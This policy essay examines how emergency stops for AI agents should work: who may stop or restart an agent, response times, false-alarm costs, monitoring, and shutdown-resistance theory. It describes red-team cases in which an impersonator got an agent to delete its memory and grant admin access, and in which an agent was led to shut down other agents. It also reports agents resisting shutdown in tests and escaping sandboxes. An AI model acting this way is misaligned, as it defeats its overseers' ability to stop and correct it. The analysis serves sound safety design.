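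The vehicle rules also leave too much undefined. In April the engineering standards body SAE commented on a draft of the reporting rules (*ADS*, 2026). It noted that a manufacturer would not have to report a car that reached its risk condition in an unsafe place, and that the draft didn't define an unsafe place. A car that blocked an ambulance could therefore count as having stopped successfully.

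A law for agents should probably require each agent to have a declared fallback and set minimum requirements for all agents. After a stop, the agent would start no new actions outside its declared fallback, and a named person would receive a list of everything still open. The safe state would have to last for a stated time with the agent program switched off. Waiting for a human answer would count as safe only if the wait could do no serious harm.

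Providers could not write the declaration alone. The company that sells the purchasing agent doesn't know when the shop's bank stops accepting cancellations, so the shop would have to supply such details. To keep the work manageable, the makers of common tools could declare how each action behaves when interrupted. One declaration for "submit a bank payment" could then cover every agent that uses the tool.

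Experiments could show how far the law can standardise the procedure for stopping an agent. Researchers could build agents for payments, email, programming and simulated hospital scheduling, stop each one hundreds of times at random moments, leave it off for a weekend, and count the duplicate payments, locked files, lost changes and missed doses. If one procedure worked well for every agent, legislators could prescribe it. If the best procedure depended mainly on the type of action, the law should set rules for payments, deletions and messages instead of for whole agents.

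Researchers should also give the same declarations to several independent assessors. If the assessors disagreed as often as the two sets of ratings in Waghmare and Sufi's study, a duty to justify a safe state would mean little until regulators agreed on what counts as a good justification.

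## Is the capability to stop missing, or the authority to use it?

Somebody has to be both able and allowed to put an agent into its safe state. A law that makes companies build stop controls helps most if the capability is missing, while a law that lets somebody order a stop helps most if the controls exist but nobody has the right to use them. The best evidence on which problem is more common comes from Perez, who studied what did and didn't stop AI systems that caused harm.

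### The incident study

He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. He settled their disagreements by fixed rules or his own judgement. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

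In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies or other private bodies withdrew the system in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and a technical control built into the system acted in 32. The last figure may understate how often built-in stops work, because one that acts before anybody gets hurt may never reach the database.

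Perez's distinction between a stop and no stop is sometimes hard to follow. He counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, as a stop. He doesn't count a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots a few days after one hit a small child, because the harm was already complete.

He also recorded why nothing stopped the 972 systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but absent. He classed 506 of these as legal gaps and 126 as technical ones. He found no case in which a stop would have been impossible in principle.

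In a legal gap, the technical means to stop a system exist, but nobody has the authority to use them or to make somebody else do so. The main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years to predict reoffending. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending or withdrawing it. In a technical gap, somebody would have to build the means first. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras couldn't distinguish from a bright sky, killing the Tesla's driver.

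### The pattern reverses for agents

The share of gaps that are legal falls as systems become more autonomous, from 87% for systems that aren't agents to 58% for those that assist a human decision and 14% for agents. The share is also low for physical harms, at 20%.

The figure for agents rests on 35 cases, five of them legal and 30 technical. If they were a random sample, the true legal share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 29%, so most gaps would still be technical. The more serious problem is that only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Perez counts as an agent any system that pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision, which includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots.

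The missing technology wasn't always a stop control. The mall robot lacked the ability to detect a child in its path and halt in time. A standard stop interface would not have given it that ability, and nobody could have sent a command fast enough.

The study's figures also imply that the most common failure with agents was not using an available stop. Of the 120 incidents involving agents, 38 ended in a stop, and in another 35 a stop was possible but absent. In the remaining 47, a stop was available but nobody used it. Neither a duty to build controls nor a new power to order a stop would by itself have changed those 47 cases.

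### How much depends on the coding

In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, the agreement score for feasibility was 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez notes that this measure tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category. There is no agreement score for the choice between a legal and a technical gap. The labels for autonomy were among the least reliable, and he did not include the breakdown by autonomy in the plan he registered in advance.

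He rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five. He had picked mostly difficult cases, so the error rate doesn't apply to the whole study, but two models can clearly make the same mistake.

The main result could depend heavily on one coding rule, which required both models to classify harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap. The rationale was that these cases mainly lacked a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks they mainly lacked a reliable filter would classify them as technical gaps.

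Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Counting those 249 as technical would cut the overall legal share from 80% to 41%, and leaving them out would cut it to 67%. Perez ran a milder test. He reversed only the 78 cases where the models had disagreed and the convention settled the answer, and the legal share fell no lower than 68%. He also reports a legal share of 83% among the gaps on which both models agreed, but both were given the same instruction, so their agreement doesn't test the convention. The convention probably has little effect on the figure for agents, but it raises the figure for other systems, which makes the contrast look sharper.

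When an agent lacked a stop, the gap was usually technical, which supporters of a universal stop interface can fairly cite. But most of those agents were vehicles and robots, so supporters can't conclude from them that the interface would have filled the gap.

In hundreds of cases, the means to stop an AI system existed but nobody had the authority to use them. These cases mostly involved deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and few would come near the threshold for an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security. Supporters of a government power can cite them, but the cases are better evidence for removal duties and stronger powers for ordinary regulators.

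Built-in controls stopped under 3% of all the systems, a figure that people who put prevention first can cite. But the study didn't test whether narrower permissions would have prevented the harm, so its results don't show that prevention should take priority over stopping.

A more useful study for this debate would cover only software agents and record, for each incident, whether a control existed, whether the person who noticed the problem could reach it, and whether that person was allowed to use it. Most software agents probably do have a control, because someone can revoke their credentials. That makes permission more important than a reader would infer from the 14%.

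### Who may stop what

On the Sunday of the duplicate paper orders, the contractor might have the password to cut off the shop's agent. If nobody has told her she is allowed to use it, she will probably try to phone the owner first. A law could require every deployer to name the people authorized to stop its agent and to keep one of them available at all times.

The other parties need limits that match what they know. One reasonable division would be:

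| Who | What they tend to know | What they could stop without asking |
|---|---|---|
| User | What they asked the agent to do | Their own task or session |
| Bystander | The harm in front of them | Physical equipment within reach |
| Deployer | The agent's purpose and its recent actions | All of its own agents |
| Provider | Faults that affect many customers | The faulty product or model |
| Cloud operator | Network traffic, but not its purpose | A server that is attacking others |
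| Regulator | Reports from many firms | Whatever a statute allows, for a limited time |

AI laws neglect bystanders more than any other group. Perez would require equipment under an agent's control, such as an oven, to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a login. This is fairly safe because a person has to be in the room to press it. Stopping a software agent doesn't require being in a particular place, so a stop that anyone could use would be open to everyone on the internet.

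Outsiders can still try to keep an agent out of their own systems, but their legal right to do so is unsettled in the United States. In 2000, eBay won an injunction against a program that kept collecting its listings despite technical blocks. LinkedIn spent more than five years in a similar dispute and won on the terms of its user agreement, without a court recognising a general right to exclude. Perez expects arguments over blocking AI agents to start from cases like these.

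US safety and environmental law offers a model for limiting the authority to stop dangerous operations. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order when going to court isn't practical, but the order lasts at most 60 days.

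### A stranger with the owner's name

An emergency stop can be used to cause harm if it responds to the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tested AI agents and often tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord.

One researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of its earlier suspicions and accepted the researcher as its owner.

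The agent then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, took a new name, and gave the impostor administrative access. The paper's summary of the case lists a system shutdown among the orders the agent obeyed, but a caption describes the agent only as beginning to prepare one.

The agent itself decided who its owner was, based on a name and a tone of voice. Perez wants one check on who sent a stop command and another on whether that person may order that particular stop, both outside the agent's control. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but this works only on Discord. They regard any system without cryptographic or multi-factor proof as vulnerable. Recognising the owner's voice would be no safer. *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) describes attacks using sounds that people hear as noise but agents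 recognise as their owner speaking.

The impostor could also do far more than stop the agent. A credential that could only stop it would have limited the damage to lost time. That can still be serious in the shop's busiest week, so the owner should be able to cancel a stolen credential without disabling everyone else's.

Agents can send malicious stop commands too. In another test, a researcher persuaded the same agent to follow a "constitution" that the researcher could edit, then added a holiday on which the agent was supposed to make other agents shut down, and the agent tried to do so. An agent should be able to stop the sub-agents it created, but a command to stop anyone else's agent should need a person's authorisation.

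Strict checks can also lock out an authorized person, such as an owner whose phone is dead. The shop could let any employee block new orders for 15 minutes with an ordinary staff login, and require a stronger credential for a full stop. It should give at least two people that credential.

### Recommending a stop and ordering one

Oil refineries have a similar problem, because the worker who first sees a leak may not know how to shut the unit down safely. US federal law assigns emergency shutdowns to qualified operators and gives other workers only a right to refuse dangerous work. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. According to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace-safety agency, federal investigators found that managers had not acted on five reports by Chevron's own experts recommending measures against the corrosion that destroyed a pipe. State rules at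 the time didn't require managers to act on those recommendations.

The state's current rule, California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, divides the authority in three:

- Any worker, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious physical harm.
- Any worker may recommend to the operator in charge that a process shut down, partly or completely.
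- The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

The employer must record every recommendation and every shutdown. Amendments that the California Department of Industrial Relations proposed in November 2025 would leave these powers unchanged.

This division would suit AI agents well. The warehouse clerk who sees pallets of paper arriving could recommend a stop, and the contractor could order one. A supplier or a member of the public could also recommend a stop, but not order one.

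Outsiders sometimes have good reason to complain. One agent that Shapira and colleagues tested had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. As an experiment, one of those researchers pressed the agent for larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the chat server. The owner then told it to stay, and it did. Nobody with authority had to consider whether the complaint justified a stop.

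The refinery rule is also weak here because it sets no deadline for answering a recommendation to shut down. Employers have 30 days to answer written hazard reports, but a deadline that long would be useless for an agent that places an order every few seconds. A rule for agents would need a much shorter deadline and a fallback. For example, if nobody answered the clerk within ten minutes, the agent could stop placing orders until somebody did.

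### Who may start it again

Restarting a refinery takes more people than stopping it. After a partial or unplanned shutdown, the California Department of Industrial Relations requires a safety review before hazardous material re-enters the process. The review must confirm that repairs match the design, the equipment works, emergency procedures are in place and the affected staff have been trained. It must include an employee who currently works in the unit.

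AI laws have no equivalent. At OpenAI in July, a review of what crashed the shared software store might have revealed the agents' message board before the tests resumed.

In factories, each maintenance worker puts a personal padlock on the switch that isolates a machine, and the machine can't start until the last padlock comes off. Stops on an agent could work the same way. If the provider had suspended an agent because of a security flaw and the shop had stopped it because of duplicate orders, both would have to release it before it could restart. The agent's own report that it had fixed the problem would not count as a release.

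A single absent or stubborn person could then keep an agent off indefinitely. Factories let a supervisor remove an absent worker's padlock after checking that the worker is safe. Similarly, a rule for agents could let a named reviewer lift a stop after checking its cause. If a regulator ordered the stop, lifting it should require the regulator's release or certification by someone named in the order.

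In the shop's case, the contractor could stop the agent by herself on Sunday. On Monday she and the owner would look for the cause, perhaps a stock count stuck at zero, and correct it. The owner could then restart the agent with a limit of five orders an hour until it had worked normally for a week.

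## Can a stop come in time, and what do false stops cost?

Someone with both the means and the right to stop an agent can still act too late, because the agent keeps working through most of the process of stopping it. After the harmful act, a person or monitoring system has to detect the problem, decide on a stop and send the command. The command then has to reach every part of the agent, and someone has to confirm that it worked.

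Suppose the shop's agent and its three sub-agents each make 20 tool calls a minute, or 80 in total. If a stop takes 30 seconds to reach all four, they make another 40 calls. If the contractor first takes ten minutes to notice the duplicate orders and five more to decide what to do, the agents make 1,200 calls before the stop is sent, so an instant stop would prevent only 40 of the 1,240. If the command misses one sub-agent and nobody finds out for three minutes, that sub-agent makes another 60.

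Detection can take far longer than this. OpenAI says eight days passed between the July break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that started OpenAI's own investigation. At Knight Capital, by contrast, staff could see the problem but lost time trying to repair the router.

### Bystanders and pilots

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. About a dozen people had walked past before one called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Two riders had briefly tried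 to pull him free, but they did not press the button either.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator caught another rider's clothing in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead pressed the button and that the rider hurt a hand. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes another case, in June, in which passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped a rider, who was unhurt.

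The campaign may have helped, but there were too few incidents to tell. People could have learned the same lesson from news of the death, and someone standing just ahead of a trapped rider may react faster than someone on the stairs alongside.

Making an escalator's stop button more prominent also has a drawback, because an abrupt stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters. According to Perez, it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

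Trained professionals also leave stops unused. Airlines set criteria for a stable approach to the runway, and pilots who don't meet them should normally go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, found that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) still puts the rate at 3% to 5%. About 4% of all approaches are unstable, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At the 3% rate, 100,000 approaches would include about 4,000 unstable ones, and only about 120 of those would end in a go-around.

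Pilots told Blajev and Curtis that they found the criteria unrealistic, and managers rarely followed up when crews ignored them. Most unstable approaches also end in an ordinary landing, and *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026), from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, warns that crews can take this as evidence that the margin was acceptable. Based on the regulator's data, continuing an unstable approach seems to make a later mishap, such as a hard landing, 80 to 100 times more likely.

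The pilots have a point, though. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis thought the existing guidance might encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. People will probably learn to ignore a rule that often requires stops that seem pointless.

Blajev and Curtis think an automated alert could be the single most effective way to improve these decisions. The British regulator also wants standard calls between the pilots. In AIN's example, one pilot announces "500 feet, unstable" and the other answers "go-around". The captain can still choose to land, but should be able to name a specific hazard that makes going around more dangerous. A shop could give its staff a similar script. If they see five identical orders in a row, they pause the agent unless somebody can name a reason for them.

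### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI's emergency procedure also makes stopping the default. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. An hour could therefore pass before a pause, and the shop's four agents would make 4,800 calls in that time.

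Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for an immediate pause once the second period runs out. OpenAI's own wording is a little softer, since it "expects" its staff to pause.

When OpenAI announced the rule in August, it covered all tool use by the then-unreleased Astra, as well as training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running a model, which might deter smaller companies from copying it.

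OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even an hour's delay would then have left plenty of time. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the system may do worse on unfamiliar behaviour.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a separate system that reviews the reasoning and actions of some customers' agents while they work. The system can stop a conversation automatically, but a harmful action may already be complete by then. A "paused" flag in an alert means only that OpenAI has registered a block, and the guide tells customers to check whether the work has stopped. Some types of request trigger alerts without an automatic stop, and one older interface lacks this monitoring.

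### Predicting when an agent will cross a line

A monitor that could predict harm would leave more time to prevent it. Prediction matters most when a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to a violation. For example, an agent might read customers' emails, save notes from them, and then send a summary outside the company that includes the raw data.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor for such cases. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and how reversible its actions are. It uses these to assign the agent one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". They used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often an agent at each level moves to another, and from this calculated the chance of a violation within the next few steps. The monitor intervenes when that chance passes a threshold.

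Of 72 test runs, 38 ended in a violation. The monitor flagged 36 of these (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught about half of the violations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe runs.

A much cruder rule would have done about as well as the monitor in this study, which Perez cites as evidence that this kind of drift is detectable. Across all 357 runs, 180 of the 186 violations happened in communication and data-handling tasks. Flagging every task of those two kinds from the start would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The study is therefore better evidence about which tasks are risky than about whether a monitor can pick out the dangerous runs among similar ones. The monitor also can't read email contents, so some of the "violations"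 may have been messages from which the agent had properly removed the sensitive data.

The warning is also too short for a person to act on. At 20 calls a minute, 3.7 steps take about 11 seconds. The agent program could block the next call in that time, but nobody could respond to an alert.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that several models refused a malicious request in words but later started inspecting files or making changes, because the program did not treat the refusal as final. A program that ended the task at the first refusal would have stopped them without predicting anything.

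### A thousand wrongful stops a day

When emergencies are rare, even a very accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider runs a million agent sessions a day and ten of them need stopping. Its monitor detects 95% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Warranted stops: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- Wrongful stops: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day
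- Warranted share: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Perfect detection would hardly help, because it would add only one more warranted stop every two days. The false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, for half of the stops to be warranted. At the 11.8% false-alarm rate from the SafetyDrift test, the provider would wrongly stop about 118,000 sessions a day.

Assuming 95% detection is probably generous too. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, half the attacks were never caught and only eight were caught every time. OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitoring misses on open-ended real-world traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

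The system could be worth having even if 99% of its stops were mistakes. If each mistaken stop costs $50 in lost time, a thousand a day cost $50,000. The system then pays for itself if the average warranted stop prevents more than about $5,300 of damage, and losing a production database could easily cost more than that.

The difficulty is that a thousand users lose time every day, mostly to prevent harm to somebody else. The loss also varies a lot between users. A false stop on a quiet Sunday would barely affect the shop, but one in the week before Christmas might cause it to run out of stock.

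OpenAI bears most of the burden when a false alarm pauses its own research, but much of the burden falls on the customer when OpenAI's monitoring wrongly stops a customer's agent. OpenAI's developer guide offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so the customer may have to work out which steps the agent had already finished and then start the task again.

A false stop does much less harm when the system can be restarted quickly. In September 2025 an escalator at the United Nations stopped just as President Trump stepped onto it. A UN spokesman told reporters that a White House videographer may have set off a safety feature (Michigan Public, 2025). The delegation still reached the next floor and a technician reset the escalator, so the main consequence was a political row.

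Perez points out that AI laws leave open who is liable for a wrongful stop. If providers are liable only for the harm they fail to stop, they have a reason to set their monitors too sensitively. If they must also compensate every customer they stop by mistake, they may wait too long. A reasonable compromise would be to require providers to review a disputed stop within a fixed time and compensate the customer only if they miss that deadline. Providers could also publish how many stops they made and how many proved warranted.

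### Milder responses first

A provider can also make false alarms less disruptive by having the first alarm hold only the agent's next risky action while a second check decides whether to stop the agent. If the second check confirms 95% of the real emergencies and 1% of the false alarms, the thousand wrongful stops fall to about ten, alongside nine warranted ones. The other 990 users have only a short wait. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two monitors built on similar models would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

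In OpenAI's existing internal monitoring, lightweight detectors check everything a model produces and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest responding by blocking the action, warning the agent, waiting for a person's approval or proposing a safer alternative. They treat the threshold as a policy choice and would set it lower for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

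For the shop, a graduated scheme might look like this:

| What the monitor finds | First response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually many orders in an hour | Slow the agent to one order every ten minutes | Some stock arrives later |
| Five identical orders in a row | Hold orders for that product until somebody confirms them | One product is delayed |
| A payment to a new bank account | Hold all payments, but allow other work | Suppliers wait for their money |
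| Use of a credential that nobody gave the agent | Stop the agent and revoke its access | The agent is off until somebody reviews it |

Starting with a mild response is risky when the harm is quick and permanent. If the monitor sends a warning first and the agent deletes the database nine seconds later, the warning has prevented nothing. The first response should therefore depend on both the strength of the evidence and whether the next action is reversible. Delaying a deletion for ten minutes usually does very little harm, so even a weak suspicion can justify it.

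### Should the law set response times?

A single deadline for every agent would make little sense. A response within an hour would have been fast enough for the July attack, which developed over days, but too slow for the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

The law could reasonably set a deadline for carrying out a stop command, because that stage has a clear start and end and the company controls most of it. A deadline for detection would be much harder to enforce, because the start of the harm is debatable and a company facing a penalty would argue for the latest date. OpenAI's investigators traced the agents' first message to one another to 12 May, but the harm could also be dated to two weeks later, when the agents first reached the internet, or to July, when they broke into Hugging Face.

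For the decision itself, the law could copy the structure of OpenAI's rule but let the number of minutes vary by agent. After a serious alert, the company would have a set time to show that the alarm was false, and would otherwise have to pause the agent.

Perez's discussion of trains suggests another approach. A rule can't shorten the time a train needs to brake, but it can limit the train's speed so that the brakes are good enough. The largest loss an agent can cause before it is stopped is roughly its maximum rate of damage multiplied by the time needed to stop it. If the shop needs 30 minutes to respond and can tolerate a loss of $500, its agent should not be able to spend more than $1,000 an hour. An owner who wants the agent to spend faster would need faster monitoring. A law could require companies to declare their response time and set the agent's limits to match. This works well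 for spending, but it is hard to apply to leaks of private data, where a single message can do all the damage.

Short deadlines can also make stops less selective. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down in June, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. With a few more days, it might have found a way to keep some users connected.

Employees also need to know that they won't get into trouble for stopping an agent by mistake. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, and AIN calls for a no-fault policy on go-arounds. London's transport byelaws, which Perez quotes, fine people for using an emergency system only if they do so "without reasonable cause". The same standard would protect a clerk who sees pallets of paper arriving and pauses the agent, even if the owner turns out to have ordered them for a sale.

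## Can a stop rely on the agent to obey?

A stop command can arrive in time and still fail because the agent works against it. Designers of emergency stops for conveyor belts don't face this problem. As Perez observes, a train resists stopping only through momentum, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. Even when Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, the company's managers and engineers were behind the scheme. Lawmakers are used to people evading orders, but have been able to assume that machines won't. An AI agent, however, may be able to work out how a stop would affect its task and choose actions that get around the stop.

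How much a stop relies on the agent's compliance depends on what the stop command acts on. If the contractor sends the shop's agent a message asking it to stop ordering paper, the agent has to comply for the message to work, but its compliance hardly matters if she revokes its credentials. A message would be enough if the agent always complied, but researchers have spent about a decade working out why such an agent is hard to build.

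### Why a goal can conflict with a stop

An agent usually can't finish its task if someone switches it off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently capable machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, as it would with almost any other objective. It doesn't have to fear death to "want" to stay on. In this literature, an agent wants something if it ranks outcomes and picks actions that lead to the higher-ranked ones.

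Learning can create the same conflict by accident. Perez reports that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that an agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid or seek interruptions if it is interrupted repeatedly. Suppose the shop's agent earns a reward for each completed order, and staff often interrupt it when it deals with one supplier. It completes fewer orders with that supplier, so it learns to avoid them, even though staff only wanted to check the invoices. If it also earned the reward whenever staff took over an order, it might learn to provoke interruptions.

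Only some learning algorithms can become "safely interruptible", meaning that interruptions don't distort what they learn. Roughly, an algorithm that scores an action by what actually happened next will lower that action's score after an interruption, while one that scores it by the best available next step can ignore the interruption. Safe interruptibility helps with training, but it doesn't prevent an agent that already understands the off switch from planning ways to avoid it.

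### When an uncertain agent defers

An agent has a reason to accept a stop if the person holding the switch may know something the agent doesn't. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models this idea mathematically.

Suppose the shop's agent is considering a bulk order that would gain the shop $100 if the owner wants it and lose $120 if she doesn't. The agent can order at once, or it can propose the order and let her block it, which leaves the shop with neither a gain nor a loss. The average results are:

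| Agent's confidence that she wants the order | Order at once | Wait for an owner who is always right | Wait for an owner who is wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $12 | $60 | $38.40 |
| 95% | $89 | $95 | $74.80 |

If the agent is 60% confident that the order is good, ordering at once is worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $120 = $12 on average. An owner who is always right would approve a good order and block a bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × $100 = $60. More generally, if U is the value of the order, waiting for such an owner is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average of U, so the agent loses nothing by deferring to her.

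The last column shows that when the owner makes mistakes, the agent should still defer at 60% confidence but does better by ignoring her at 95%. Russell argues that only an agent that stays uncertain about its objective will reliably let people switch it off. In this example, that uncertainty must also outweigh the agent's doubts about the owner's judgement. Conitzer adds that people have to act on their judgement, and they may be tempted to keep a dangerous system running because it is useful.

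### Patience, penalties and absolute priority

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about what he calls the shutdown problem. As Perez summarises them, agents that meet seemingly modest conditions on how they make choices will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen this incentive.

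Suppose the shop earns $10 for every day the agent stays on. An agent that cares only about tomorrow would give up at most $10 to prevent a stop, but one that gives equal weight to the next 100 days would give up as much as $1,000. The developer could try to cancel the incentive by rewarding the agent for being off. But if that reward is worth more than the remaining work, the agent has a reason to get itself stopped. The reward has to equal the value of the remaining work exactly, and any new order would change that value.

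A heavy penalty for disobedience doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent loses a million points for disobeying, it will still disobey for a task worth two million. According to Perez, Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that an ordinary scale of values can't express the rule that an agent must never disobey a stop, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward.

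Their alternative is to give the stop command absolute priority. The agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, the way a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. They concede, as Perez notes, that the systems around the agent must also be able to stop it safely. Absolute priority could also make an agent useless, because the agent might refuse any job with even a tiny risk of missing a stop command.

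Giving a language model such a ranking is a further problem. Conitzer points out that a goal in a prompt is only one influence on a model's output, and that training teaches goals imperfectly.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

Conitzer's own proposal is an agent whose main goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. The agent would do the work if it were too weak to shut itself down. An agent powerful enough to be dangerous would be able to shut itself down and would do so, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

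To make this happen quickly, Conitzer would put the agent inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one would be just strong enough that an escape would start to worry the developers. An agent that escaped it would find a simple shutdown button while still inside the much stronger outer sandbox. Developers could add other ways for the agent to shut itself down in response to particular dangers. If they feared that the agent might gain unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a public website that shuts the agent down after a single visit, and tell the agent about it.

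Conitzer discusses many ways a shutdown valve could go wrong. The agent might do damage on its way to shutting down, or first launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Earlier training to complete every task could lead it to delay shutting down. People could come to depend on an agent that works for years and then suddenly finds the shutdown button. After a shutdown, developers might restart the agent in a stronger inner sandbox, which would defeat the valve's purpose.

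The proposal also doesn't cover most of the emergencies that a stop interface is for. The valve responds to excessive capability, so an ordinary agent that places forty duplicate orders for paper because of a bad stock count would never trigger it.

### How often agents resist

Perez says that some frontier models have resisted being shut down in controlled tests, even when instructed to allow it. He stresses that the tests use artificial dilemmas, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in real use.

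Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, studied more ordinary situations. They used language models to write realistic scenarios with no malicious person or instruction, and ran 21 agents through them. In one scenario, an agent that summarises patients' records at an overwhelmed hospital has fallen behind. A misaligned agent might send the records to an outside service to speed things up. Another language model judged whether each agent's reasoning or actions were risky, and people checked its judgements.

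Resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour in this study. Perez gives its rate as 15.8%, compared with 26% for minimising effort. The figure measures risky behaviour in scenarios written around that motive, not how often agents disobey stop commands. Language models both wrote and judged the scenarios. The results also varied a good deal with the role the prompt gave the agent and how real the prompt made the situation seem.

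So neither kind of test gives a failure rate for agents in real use. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, agents got past barriers meant to contain them. Perez cites this as evidence that agents now defeat controls outside the laboratory, but getting past a barrier is different from refusing an order to stop.

If agents disobeyed stop commands at a rate close to even the lower figure, 16%, a stop that relied on obedience would exceed the one-in-ten failure limit for IEC 61508's least demanding level.

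### Putting the stop out of the agent's reach

Perez concludes that instructions and training can't reliably enforce a stop, so the stop must work through controls that the agent can't alter, disable or bypass. Thornley's theorems also support this design, because an agent has less reason to tamper with a stop if it would lose more than it could gain by doing so.

For the shop, the service that revokes credentials should run under an account the agent can't use, on a computer where it can't execute commands. The agent also shouldn't be able to issue itself new credentials, change the list of people who may stop it, or edit the log of its actions. A reviewer could list everything the agent's access lets it change and check that no part of the stop is included. An agent that uses the owner's administrator login would probably fail this check.

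A capable agent may find a security flaw that lets it interfere with a stop meant to be out of its reach. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July, so a stop service on that cluster might not have been safe from them. Chip-level stops could be harder to reach, but they are still proposals.

People can be a weak point too. Conitzer notes that an agent in a strong sandbox could still use text messages to convince someone to change the system around it. If the shop's agent emailed the contractor that the forty orders were for a sale, she might cancel the stop. She should check with the owner before doing so.

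### What training still adds

Revoking the agent's access from outside stops it immediately. A controlled stop is much easier if the agent cooperates by finishing its current step and listing unfinished tasks. Training the agent to accept stops also makes gaps in the outside controls less dangerous, because an agent that accepts a stop won't look for a credential that someone forgot to revoke.

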